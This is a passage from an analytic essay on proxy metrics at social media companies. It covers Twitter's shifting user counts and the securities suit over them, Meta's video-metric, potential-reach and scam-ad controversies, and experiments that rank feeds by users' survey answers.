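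In April the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reminded Twitter to disclose the measures its managers used. Twitter replied that it already published the growth in "ad engagements" (users' responses to ads), which had risen 70% in late 2014. This was a weak proxy for how much people used Twitter. One former employee said managers had raised the limit on how many ads a person could see to compensate for slow user growth. If people read 10% fewer tweets but see twice as many ads per tweet, they still see 80% more ads.

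Noto told investors in July not to expect sustained growth in monthly users for "a considerable period of time". The shares lost about 40% of their value between the day before the April results and the day after the July results, though monthly users had risen in each report. Weak user figures were only part of the reason, because Twitter also cut its revenue forecast for the year in April.

### What shareholders alleged and what the court decided

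Shareholders sued Twitter in September 2016, alleging that it had concealed that daily use was flat or falling, causing investors to overpay for shares between February and July 2015. According to Claims Journal, they said the price dropped 20% when Twitter acknowledged the truth. The one-day fall in July was nearly 15%, but the case counted losses up to 3 August, which probably explains the difference.

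They also alleged that Twitter's growth in monthly users was of low quality, because Twitter had raised the count by prompting people with dormant accounts to log in and because the count included fake accounts. One former employee claimed to have reported the fake accounts to a manager and been told to "do your job and be quiet".

The shareholders said daily users fell by 3.2 million, from 109 million in November to 105.8 million in the first quarter. Both figures match the result of multiplying Twitter's monthly users by 80% and then by the ratio of daily to monthly users in the top 20 markets. That calculation assumes those markets still had exactly 80% of monthly users in early 2015. If their share had risen to 82.5%, daily users there would not have fallen. The drop in the ratio is therefore much better established than a drop in the number of daily users.

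In April, Noto gave investors a reason for not publishing the ratio. It differed between markets, so a change in the mix of users could make it misleading. Suppose Twitter has 200 million monthly users in mature markets, where half use it every day, and 84 million in emerging markets, where a fifth do. The overall ratio is 41%. If Twitter gains 40 million monthly users in emerging markets and nothing else changes, it has 8 million more daily users, but the ratio falls to 39%.

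This is a sound statistical point, but it doesn't explain Twitter's silence very well. The company could have published the ratio for each group of markets, as Judge Jon Tigar pointed out. According to Goodwin, a briefing for executives before the February call also showed the ratio falling in both the top 20 markets and the emerging ones. Within a year, Twitter was calling DAU the one engagement metric it looked at "holistically".

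In October 2017 Tigar let most of the case proceed. He was deciding only whether the complaint was good enough to continue, and at that stage a judge has to assume that the facts alleged are true. He had not found that Twitter misled investors, as the opening of a Courthouse News report said. Tigar held that Twitter had no general duty to publish its number of daily users, but that once it had told investors monthly growth had turned around, it could not leave out bad news if doing so made that statement misleading.

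He dismissed the claim about low-quality growth because Twitter had never said that its growth was wholly organic, and it had disclosed both the automated apps and an estimate that fake accounts made up less than 5% of monthly users. The allegation still had some basis. In September 2015 Noto himself told investors that Twitter's more recent monthly users were "lower quality", meaning less likely to become daily users.

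In April 2020 Tigar ruled that a jury could find four of the executives' statements fraudulent. Weeks later, Goodwin notes, Tigar found that the shareholders had offered no evidence to support their claims about two other statements, on ad engagements and timeline views.

On 20 September 2021, the day jury selection had been due to start, Twitter (2021) announced that it would pay $809.5 million to settle the case. The company, Costolo and Noto denied any wrongdoing, and the settlement included no finding of fault. Tigar (2022) approved it in November 2022 in *In re Twitter Inc. Securities Litigation*. The D&O Diary (2021), a blog about lawsuits against company directors, ranked it as the 18th largest settlement of its kind.

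Cases that survive this long usually settle. Of more than 5,000 such lawsuits filed since 1996, only nine had gone to trial and reached a verdict. The size of the payment suggests that Twitter thought it could lose, but it doesn't show whether the executives meant to deceive anyone.

### "Monetizable" daily users

From 2016 Twitter published the percentage growth in its daily users but not the number of them. When the SEC questioned this in 2017, Twitter answered that the growth rate mattered more, Fortune (2017) reported. Some investors assumed the number was low. Fortune (2018) quotes Ross Gerber, an investor who guessed 60 million and thought that a company hides a number when "it's not good". Twitter's later figures put the number at about 115 million, nearly twice his guess.

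In February 2019 Twitter finally disclosed its number of daily users, which it called "monetizable" daily active users (mDAU). Twitter (2019) defined these as people who log in on a given day through its website or through apps that can show ads. It had 126 million, up 9% in a year. Monthly users had fallen by 9 million to 321 million, and Twitter said it would stop reporting them after one more quarter. Its shares dropped 8% in early trading, according to Reuters' *Twitter's user base falls for Q4* (2019), but Twitter had also given a weak revenue forecast.

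Twitter had a reasonable case for the new measure, although the timing looks bad and AdExchanger treated it as a way of drawing attention from the old one. Twitter said it could have reported a larger number by choosing a broader definition, as other companies had. Monthly users had also become a poor guide to revenue, which grew 24% while monthly users fell 3%. Twitter attributed the fall partly to sending fewer emails and putting the health of the service first, including by removing suspicious accounts. People who use Twitter would probably welcome both changes, so the service may have improved while the number of monthly users fell.

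The new definition made comparison with 2014 impossible. eMarketer's *Four Takeaways from Twitter’s Q4 Earnings* calculated that mDAU was 39% of monthly users in late 2018. The earlier figure was 48%, but Twitter warned that the older ratios covered only selected markets and included people using apps that could not show ads.

Counting only "monetizable" users also moved the metric closer to revenue and further from what users value. Twitter counted someone who opened the official app by mistake but not someone who read tweets for an hour a day in an app without ads. Its 2019 definition also left out people who saw tweets without logging in, though Twitter had wanted credit for them in 2014.

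### Miscounted and fake accounts

Even a narrow definition is hard to apply. In April 2022, Twitter admitted that it had overstated mDAU for nearly three years. In March 2019 it had introduced a way to link several accounts, and whenever someone used their main account, it counted each linked account as another active user. Shacknews' *Twitter (TWTR) Q1 2022 results reveal incorrect mDAU stats* lists overcounts of 1.4 million for the last quarter of 2020 and 1.9 million for the last quarter of 2021. PYMNTS puts the overcount at just under 1% of the total. According to Nairametrics (2022), this was Twitter's second such admission. In 2017 it had found that it was overcounting monthly users by 1 to 2 million.

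Fake accounts were a larger source of uncertainty. Twitter estimated that they made up fewer than 5% of mDAU, a ceiling about five times the linked-account error, and said that the estimate required "significant judgment". It had given the same ceiling in 2014, when it counted monthly users. A larger sample would not remove the uncertainty, because reviewers would still have to decide whether an account that posts only slogans belongs to an enthusiast or a program.

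On 13 May 2022, just after agreeing to buy Twitter for $44 billion, Elon Musk tweeted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" until he saw support for the 5% figure for fake accounts. The shares fell 9.7% that day to $40.72, according to *Twitter, Inc*, a notice from Glancy Prongay & Murray, a law firm seeking investors to represent. Musk had offered $54.20 a share, so he stood to gain from any reason to withdraw or pay less, just as Twitter gained from a low estimate. He completed the purchase that October at the original price, and no court decided how many accounts were fake.

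People who sold Twitter shares during those months sued Musk over his public statements about the deal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2023) let part of their case go ahead. In Quinn Emanuel's *Defendant's Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2026), filed on 1 May, his lawyers asked the court to overturn the judgment against him, order a new trial, or limit the judgment to some of the sellers.

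### Meta counts people across its apps

Meta's shares have also fallen sharply after weak user figures. On 26 July 2018 they lost 19% of their value, or about $119 billion, after Facebook reported fewer daily users in Europe. On 3 February 2022 they lost 26%, or more than $230 billion, after Facebook's daily users fell from 1.930 billion to 1.929 billion, its first quarterly decline.

Both times Meta's shares fell, the company had given investors reasons to sell besides its user numbers. In 2018 it warned that revenue growth would slow and profit margins would shrink. In 2022 its revenue forecast was weak, and it expected Apple's new privacy rules to cost it about $10 billion that year. If the loss of users alone had caused the 2022 fall, investors would have valued each lost user at more than $200,000. The loss of a million users probably mattered mainly as a sign that Facebook had stopped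 growing and that people were leaving for TikTok.

By then Meta had started to publish an estimate of how many people used at least one of its apps, and had said that it would eventually stop giving figures for Facebook alone, as Forrester's *Social Media Q4 Earnings Roundup* noted in 2019. The estimate counts someone who uses both Facebook and Instagram only once, but AdExchanger remarked that it also makes losses harder to see. If 100 people use both Facebook and WhatsApp and 30 of them give up Facebook, the count is still 100, though WhatsApp shows those 30 far fewer ads than Facebook did.

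In its results for early 2022, Meta (2022) quoted Mark Zuckerberg as saying, "More people use our services today than ever before". This statement could be true whether or not Facebook was growing. Meta stopped reporting Facebook's own users in 2024. The results it published in January 2026 gave one user count, about 3.6 billion "daily active people" across its apps, alongside figures for ads and revenue.

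### Choosing which number to publish

Earlier links in the chain lose information because the proxy is imperfect. At this link, the company being judged also chooses the proxy, defines it and decides when to stop using it. Twitter's record illustrates how many options a company has.

| Measure | What it covers | What Twitter did |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline views | How much content people look at | Replaced after a decline in 2014 |
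| Wider audience | Includes people who see tweets without logging in | Promoted in 2014 |
| Ad engagements | Responses to ads | Offered to the SEC in 2015 as a sign of user engagement |
| Growth in daily users | A percentage without the number | Published from 2016 |
| Monthly users | Anyone active in a month | Retired in 2019 after a decline |
| Monetizable daily users | People logged in where ads can appear | Published as a number from 2019 |

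Picking the most flattering figure misleads investors even if every published figure is accurate. Suppose a company has five measures of its performance, each equal to the truth plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and the same standard deviation. On average, the highest of the five will overstate the truth by 1.16 standard deviations. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement is still 0.82 standard deviations. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law again, but here the selection is among measures instead of posts.

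Investors could subtract the expected overstatement if they knew how many measures the company had considered. Otherwise they have to guess, and Gerber's guess shows that they can be too harsh as well as too trusting. A company could remove much of the doubt by publishing the old measure beside the new one for a few years. Twitter did part of this in 2019 when it gave investors daily figures back to 2016, but it stopped publishing monthly figures just as they were falling.

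The choice of which number to publish can also affect the people who use the service. While Twitter still reported monthly users, any employee who proposed sending fewer emails was also proposing something that would make the published count look worse to shareholders. Once Twitter reported only monetizable daily users, an email that brought someone back once a month added much less to the published count, but a notification that brought them back every day added more.

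## Meta's advertising revenue as a target

Investors care how many users a platform has mainly because advertisers will pay to reach those users. Advertising supplied almost all of Meta's $164.5 billion in revenue in 2024. Revenue is the last proxy in the chain, and Meta's efforts to protect it also affect what people see in their feeds.

### How an impression becomes money

When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta runs an instant auction for each ad space in the feed. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* lists three inputs: the advertiser's bid, how likely this user is to act on the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance. In outline, Meta combines them like this:

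total value = bid × p(action) + quality adjustment

The ad with the highest total value wins Meta's ad auction. Jon Loomer (2025) points out that if the highest bid always won, the advertisers with the most money would dominate even if their ads were terrible.

Suppose two shops advertise the same $60 shoes. The real shop spends $40 on each pair, so it can't afford to bid more than $20 per sale. The fake shop takes the money and sends nothing, so it can bid $45 and still make a profit.

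| Per 1,000 impressions | Real shop | Fake shop |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per sale | $20 | $45 |
| Predicted sales | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bid × predicted sales | $20 | $27 |
| Quality adjustment | +$2 | −$3 |
| Total value | $22 | $24 |

The fake shop wins, even though fewer people buy from it and Meta has marked it down for quality. If the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up, Meta earns $25, while the fake shop's customers lose an average of $36. If the real shop had won, one customer would have paid $60 for shoes that were worth, say, $75 to them.

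Revenue partly reflects what users gain, since the auction favours ads that people act on and most purchases probably leave the buyer better off. But it records only what the advertiser paid, so $25 from a fraudster counts the same as $25 from a shoemaker. Fraudsters also have an advantage in the auction, because they have no product to supply and can spend more on ads.

### The wrong average for video ads

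Advertisers rely on the platform's own figures to decide what an ad is worth. In September 2016 Facebook admitted that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. It had told the advertising group Publicis that the average was probably 60% to 80% too high, according to Fortune (2016).

Facebook had divided the total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, instead of by everyone who watched at all. Suppose an ad starts automatically for 100 people. Eighty scroll past after one second and 20 watch for 20 seconds, for a total of 480 seconds. The true average is 4.8 seconds, but Facebook's method gives 24.

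If another 80 people then scroll past after one second, the true average falls to 3.1 seconds, but Facebook's figure rises to 28 because it adds their 80 seconds to the total without counting them as viewers. An ad could therefore appear to perform better because more people scrolled past it.

A group of small advertisers sued, alleging that the average was 150% to 900% too high. Nieman Lab's *Did Facebook's faulty data push news publishers to make terrible decisions* (2018) describes two cases that Facebook allegedly called typical in an internal summary. In one, the average had risen from 2.0 to 17.5 seconds, and in the other from 2.4 to 17.3 seconds.

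The disagreement is about how many people scrolled past within three seconds. An error of 60% to 80% implies that 56% to 63% of viewers stayed that long, while the two internal cases imply 11% and 14%. The lower shares are believable for silent ads in a fast-moving feed, but two examples chosen by the plaintiffs can't establish the average.

The advertisers also alleged that engineers had known of the problem for over a year, and quoted an unnamed employee on a plan to "obfuscate the fact that we screwed up the math". Facebook replied that the plaintiffs had taken documents out of context and that it had told customers about the error on discovering it. It also said the mistake had not affected billing, since it did not charge by average viewing time. But the error could still have affected what advertisers paid, because an advertiser may bid more if it believes people watch for 17 seconds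 when they actually watch for two.

Facebook settled for $40 million in October 2019 but maintained that it had done nothing wrong. The plaintiffs said they might have won as much as $200 million at trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook's bogus video claims just cost it $40 million* (2019). Their lawyers were due to receive about $12 million of the settlement. The settlement did not establish how large the error was or when Facebook knew about it.

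### Whether the error drove publishers to video

Many journalists blame the inflated figures for the "pivot to video", in which news publishers laid off writers and hired people to make videos. Nieman Lab (2019) collected angry reactions from journalists who pointed out that their laid-off colleagues would get none of the settlement.

Facebook encouraged publishers to expect video to dominate the platform. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg said he wouldn't be surprised if most of what people saw on Facebook was video within five years, and one of his vice presidents predicted that it would "probably be all video". Publishers had reason to think that Facebook knew more than they did about its users.

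The timing makes the viewing-time error less likely to be the main cause. Nieman Lab lists seven publishers that cut staff or written work as they moved toward video, and only Mashable did so before Facebook admitted the mistake. The other six announced their cuts in 2017, months after the admission. Some of them may have made their plans earlier, and Facebook had admitted only to the smaller error. But Digiday's *Facebook's video metrics screw-up, explained* judged at the time that the mistake was not big enough to make publishers reconsider.

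Publishers also had contrary evidence. A 2016 Reuters Institute study of 30 news sites found that 6.5% of pages had video, but visitors spent only about 2.5% of their time on those pages. The Columbia Journalism Review attributes the failed bet on video by Mic, a news site for young adults, to the expectations that came with its venture capital. The false average probably made a popular idea look safer, and many publishers would have pursued it anyway.

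### Accounts presented as people

Before advertisers buy ads, Meta shows them an estimate of how many people are in their chosen audience. Meta called this "potential reach". Advertisers sued in 2018, alleging that Meta had presented a count of accounts as a count of people. A count of accounts includes fake accounts and counts someone with two accounts twice. The original complaint drew on an industry report that Facebook's estimate for every US state exceeded that state's population.

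*Plaintiffs' Trial Brief* (2025), by the advertisers' lawyers at Cohen Milstein, quotes an internal description of potential reach as "arguably the single most important number" in the tool for creating ads. When some employees considered correcting the number, others objected that this would reduce revenue. The product manager in charge replied that it was "revenue we should have never made". The chief revenue officer resisted relabelling the number as a count of accounts because the "people-based narrative" was key to what Meta was selling.

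The size of the error is again in dispute. The plaintiffs' statistics expert estimates that the inflation averages about 50% worldwide and is 35% to 50% in the United States. Cohen Milstein's *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, the firm's summary of the case, mentions possible overstatements of 200% to 400%, far above what the same lawyers planned to prove at trial. A Meta vice president acknowledged internally that more than 10% of the company's "people" were fake or duplicate accounts.

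Meta argues in its defence that it described potential reach as an estimate, that advertisers did not use the number to set their budgets, and that they paid only for clicks or impressions they received. An advertiser who sees that $100 of ads brought in four sales can indeed decide whether to continue without knowing the size of the audience.

The plaintiffs answer that the auction spreads the harm, because some advertisers budget more when they think the audience is larger, and their extra bids raise the price for everyone. In the shoe example, the winner's payment depends on the runner-up's total value. If a misleading estimate raises that value by $2, the winner pays $2 more, even if the winner never looked at potential reach. The mechanism is sound, but the plaintiffs still have to prove how many advertisers responded this way.

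No jury has heard the case. A trial was due to start on 14 October 2025, but in August Meta asked to send most of the advertisers' claims to private arbitration. Judge James Donato refused, noting that Meta had mentioned arbitration only once in seven years. MediaPost's *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid* reports that Meta's appeal was pending in 2026. Cohen Milstein lists no ruling after December 2025.

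### Revenue from scam ads

The fake shoe shop is invented, but Meta has estimated how much it earns from advertisers like it. In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* described internal documents in which Meta projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In another document, Meta estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

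Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If p is the probability of fraud, S the harm of leaving a scammer on the site, and B the harm of banning an honest business, then a ban does more good than harm when p × S is greater than (1 − p) × B. A 95% threshold is therefore right only if a mistaken ban is 19 times as bad as a missed scammer. That ratio is hard to defend, because a mistaken ban can ruin a small business, but a scammer can take many people's savings.

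Meta had a milder response for suspected scammers below the threshold. It charged them more to win an auction, a practice it called "penalty bids". In the shoe example, the result depends on the size of the penalty.

| Penalty on the fake shop | Winner | Meta earns | Users gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fake shop | $25 | −$36 |
| $1 | Fake shop | $26 | −$36 |
| $6 | Real shop | $16 | +$15 |

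A small penalty makes fraud slightly more profitable for Meta and protects nobody, while a larger one gives the ad space to the real shop and costs Meta money. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue declined slightly, which suggests that at least some of the penalties were large enough to displace scam ads.

Meta's personalization system treats a click on a scam ad as a sign of interest, so people who click on these ads are likely to see more of them. The people who are easiest to deceive may therefore see the most scam ads.

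Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025 and had reduced user reports of scam ads by 58% in 18 months. The fall in reports is encouraging, but reports are another proxy for how many scam ads users see. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, and people who get no answer may stop reporting.

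### A limit on what enforcement could cost

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to a February 2025 document. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

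A guardrail is a rule that lets a team pursue one goal only while a more important metric stays above a set level. Here the team could reduce fraud as long as revenue fell by no more than 0.15%. Facebook had a similar rule in 2020, when employees could propose fixes to its ranking as long as the "meaningful social interactions" score did not fall materially.

Guardrails are often sensible. This one counted revenue from honest ads that Meta blocked by mistake, so it discouraged careless bans. A company could also limit how much fraud a revenue team may cause.

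But a guardrail limits how much revenue a measure can cost, regardless of how much good it would do. Suppose one measure would prevent 5% of users' losses to scams and cost 0.1% of revenue, and another would prevent 50% and cost 0.4%. The second prevents two and a half times as much loss per dollar of lost revenue, but a team with a limit of 0.15% can choose only the first.

Verifying every advertiser's identity is a real example of the second kind of measure. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which reprints the investigation and its follow-ups, reports that verification quickly reduced scam ads by up to 29% in Meta's tests. Meta estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue, a share 32 times the guardrail. It decided to verify them only where the law required it. Stone said that verification is "not a silver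 bullet" and that advertisers Meta considers verified now supply 70% of its revenue.

Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, so enforcement now protected that profit, and Meta complied. But Meta's system showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, and staff acknowledged in a document that the harm would move with the ads.

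Meta sells ads in China that are aimed at people abroad. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of this revenue, which shows that Meta could reduce these ads quickly. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. An internal document linked the pause in the team's work to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

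Regulators can also choose a proxy that fails. Meta learned that Japanese officials were judging its progress by searching its public library of ads. Staff found the most common search terms, searched for them repeatedly and deleted the suspicious ads that appeared. Stone said this also removed the ads from Meta's platforms, so some users did benefit. But the search results improved faster than the platforms, because ads that nobody searched for could stay up.

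Meta planned to lower the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. If the original estimate was roughly right, the share would still be more than half its original size after three years.

The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta over scam ads in April 2026, and Santa Clara County did so in May. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over the ads, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026). The state wants Meta to give up its profits from the ads and accept a court-appointed monitor.

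The outcome is uncertain. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that in a related case, Meta argues its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping every misleading ad from users. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissing another suit "very compelling". But a different court let users pursue a claim that Meta broke its promises to combat fraudulent ads, and that ruling was on appeal in July.

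### Would subscriptions be better?

Advertising is not the only reason for a company to maximize engagement, though critics often blame it for the way feeds rank posts. Jannach and Jugovac (2019), in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, found that flat-rate subscription services often pursue engagement too, because they regard it as a proxy for retention. Cunningham believes that Netflix, like the social platforms, ranks mainly by predicted engagement.

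Like the social platforms, Netflix needs a proxy it can measure faster than its real goal, because few subscribers cancel in any month. If 2% cancel each month and a better recommender would reduce that to 1.98%, an experiment would need about 8 million people in each group to detect the change reliably, by a standard rule of thumb. Advertising therefore can't be the only reason companies rely on engagement.

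Advertising changes what an extra hour of use is worth to a company. If a social app shows 60 ads an hour and earns $15 per 1,000 impressions, another hour brings in 90 cents. On a plan without ads, another hour brings Netflix nothing that month, and it helps later only if it makes the viewer less likely to cancel. Someone who already watches every evening probably won't cancel, so Netflix has less reason to keep that person watching late into the night.

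Subscriptions also create a distortion, because a company can profit from people who never watch and forget to cancel. But subscribers at least pay for the service themselves, so they can stop paying. Someone cheated by a fake shoe shop can't stop paying Meta, because the shop is the one that pays for the ads. Switching to subscriptions would remove most of the revenue from scam ads, but companies would probably still rank posts by engagement.

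## Ranking feeds by what people say they value

A subscription service that ranks by engagement has little more information about what its users value than a service that sells ads, but either could ask them. YouTube has used star ratings in its ranking since 2016, and in the 2023 Twitter audit, a feed based on what people said they wanted contained less anger than Twitter's own. Since then, other companies and outside researchers have tried several ways of adding what people say they value to the ranking score.

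### One question about each Reel

In January 2026 Meta described a survey that helps rank Reels, the short videos on Facebook. Each day Meta asks viewers in some randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for who sees the survey and who responds, then reduces each one to a yes or a no.

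The survey showed that Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests were poor. When the rules identified a video as a match, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. The rules found 45.4% of the actual matches and were right about 59.5% of all videos. Together, Meta's figures imply that about 39% of the videos were matches, so assuming that no video matched would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were.

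| Out of 1,000 videos, 393 of them matches | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Other videos wrongly identified as matches | 191 | 151 |

The survey model is a small layer added to the main ranker, which already predicts actions such as likes and shares. The layer uses those predictions, along with some information about the viewer and the video, to estimate how likely the viewer is to say the video matches their interests. Meta gives videos with high estimates a modest boost and demotes those with low estimates.

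In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention also improved but doesn't say by how much, or how long the test ran. The better ratings came from real users, but those users answered the same question that Meta had trained the model to predict, and their answers don't show that they were happier with their time on Reels overall.

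Survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5% of views and that people click on fewer than 2% of those surveys, which yields fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, the far more plentiful data on clicks and watch time would outweigh these answers. Kuaishou's engineers therefore gave the survey its own small set of parameters, which the behavioural data cannot change. They also trained the main ranker on pairs of videos to score the one with the better survey answer higher.

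In seven-day tests in two settings, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. But Kuaishou shows the survey only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. People who swipe away at once never see it, so Kuaishou gets the least feedback on the videos they most dislike.

### A question chosen because it predicts return

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta looked for a survey question that would predict whether people come back. They asked users how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one in front of them. They compared this question with the interest question and with "Was this video worth your time?" Each question received between 59,000 and 76,000 answers across 18 countries. The researchers showed the surveys at random, even to people who had skipped the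 video.

Without any survey answers, a model was right 78% of the time about whether someone would return the next day. Adding the answer to the return question raised this to 83%. Neither of the other questions, one of which Meta uses for Reels, significantly improved the prediction. This is compatible with Meta's claim that the Reels model improved retention, because a question that doesn't predict who will return may still help choose videos that make each person slightly more likely to return.

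The same distinction makes the rise to 83% less impressive. Someone who opens the app every morning may say "very likely" under any video, in which case the answer mostly reflects habit. The model accounted for four weeks of past use, but that may not capture the whole habit. Asking the same people about several videos each would be a better test, because a ranker has to choose among videos for one person.

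For the live test, the researchers predicted everyone's answers and adjusted a video's ranking only at the extremes, boosting it if the probability of a positive answer was above 76% and demoting it if the probability was below 38%. After 14 days, visits per user were up by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026%. For a person who opens the app five times a day, that is one extra visit in about 22 months. Complaints changed more, with reports of bad content falling by 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" falling by 2.6%.

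The drop in complaints suggests people liked the new selection better. But people answer the return question by predicting their own behaviour, whether or not they approve of it. Someone who can't stop using the app can truthfully answer "very likely". Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day predictions and a 14-day test do not establish longer-term value to users.

The method for choosing a survey question is a bigger problem. "Worth your time" sounds closer to what people value, but a company would discard that question if it kept only those whose answers predict whether users return the next day.

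### How much a predicted answer tells

The platform at the 2024 industry workshop reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which is weak. If both follow bell curves, a ranker choosing between two posts by predicted answer would have a 56% chance of picking the one the user would rate higher, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That small advantage adds up over thousands of posts. Some of the error comes from the answers themselves, since someone may give a video four stars today and three tomorrow. If two ratings of the same video by the same person correlated at 0.5, the prediction would correlate at 0.28 with that person's settled opinion.

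It also matters which subjects a model predicts badly. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms found the same prediction model worked better on some subjects than on others, with cats and politics as the example. Meta's layer also relies heavily on predicted engagement, so if two videos have the same predicted likes, shares and watch time, it can only tell them apart using its other inputs. The survey responses mostly determine how much each kind of engagement counts. That is better than having a team choose the weights in a month, but it reveals little about what people value that their behaviour didn't already show.

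Surveys also can't correct mistakes that users share. Someone who believes a false claim about a vaccine may honestly rate it "informative", and the people who know enough to mark it down least need protection from it. Still, ratings seem to contain some information about accuracy. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Most remained, so a platform would still need separate judgements of accuracy, like those YouTube pays its evaluators to make.

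Surveys are harder to game than buttons, because the platform chooses who answers. Suppose 1,000 people organize against a video that gets a million views. They can file 1,000 reports, but if the platform surveys a random 0.5% of views, it will reach only about five of them, along with nearly 5,000 other viewers. Creators can more easily game the model that predicts survey answers, because it relies partly on likes and shares, which they have years of practice at getting.

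### Who chooses the question

Small changes in a survey question's wording can change the answers. Participants at the workshop had often found that asking whether a post makes you angry gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones that went up to "absolutely outstanding".

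The choice of subject matters more. Suppose one viewer gives these answers about three invented videos.

| Video | Matches my interests | Likely to return for more | Worth my time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football highlights | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Car crash compilation | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| First-aid lesson | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Each question puts a different video first, and the company can't tell from the answers which question to use. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Demoting misinformation may well be right, but in such a case the survey makes the company's decision look like the users' own.

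The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends relying first on preferences that users express through controls and settings, and using surveys and predictions where those are missing. But few people use these controls, and Meta's choice of default for hiding like counts made far more difference than users' preferences did. According to a 2021 Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

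The Knight-Georgetown Institute also suggests using external surveys of regret to check whether a platform serves its users' long-term preferences. That seems more promising, because the company would not choose the question others use to judge it.

### Re-ranking Facebook, Reddit and X from outside

Outside researchers can also choose what a feed's ranking aims for. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ranking methods without the platforms' cooperation. Three came from a competition judged by academics, and the researchers chose the other two. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. The 9,386 American participants installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. For 2,729 of them, the feeds kept the platforms' normal ranking.

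In the table, "bridging" posts are those that software rated high on qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The last three columns give the change in active minutes per day.

| Method | Polarization (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging posts | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Promote bridging posts, demote toxic ones | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
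| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Replace political posts with ones both parties should like | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add news from reliable sources | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five methods, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, though only the second and last methods had statistically significant effects on their own. One component of polarization, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, just short of the usual standard of significance. The researchers compare that change to two and a half years of the gap's recent growth in the United States. Well-being did not change, and the estimate is precise enough that an effect larger than 0.04 SD is unlikely.

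Participants reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD. The researchers had asked whether they had recently felt a meaningful connection with others on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen something bad for the world. The news and stereotype methods accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar political posts may have been unpleasant or may have displaced posts that people valued. These methods promoted what the researchers considered good for society, but they partly frustrated the desire for connection with which the chain begins.

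In the paper's headline figures, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The paper presents these as averages over all five methods, but they nearly match its separate figures for the two bridging methods alone, and the five results for X in the table average only 0.13 minutes. The individual results are therefore a better guide. Demoting toxic posts raised time on X by about 16% and cut time on Facebook by about 7%.

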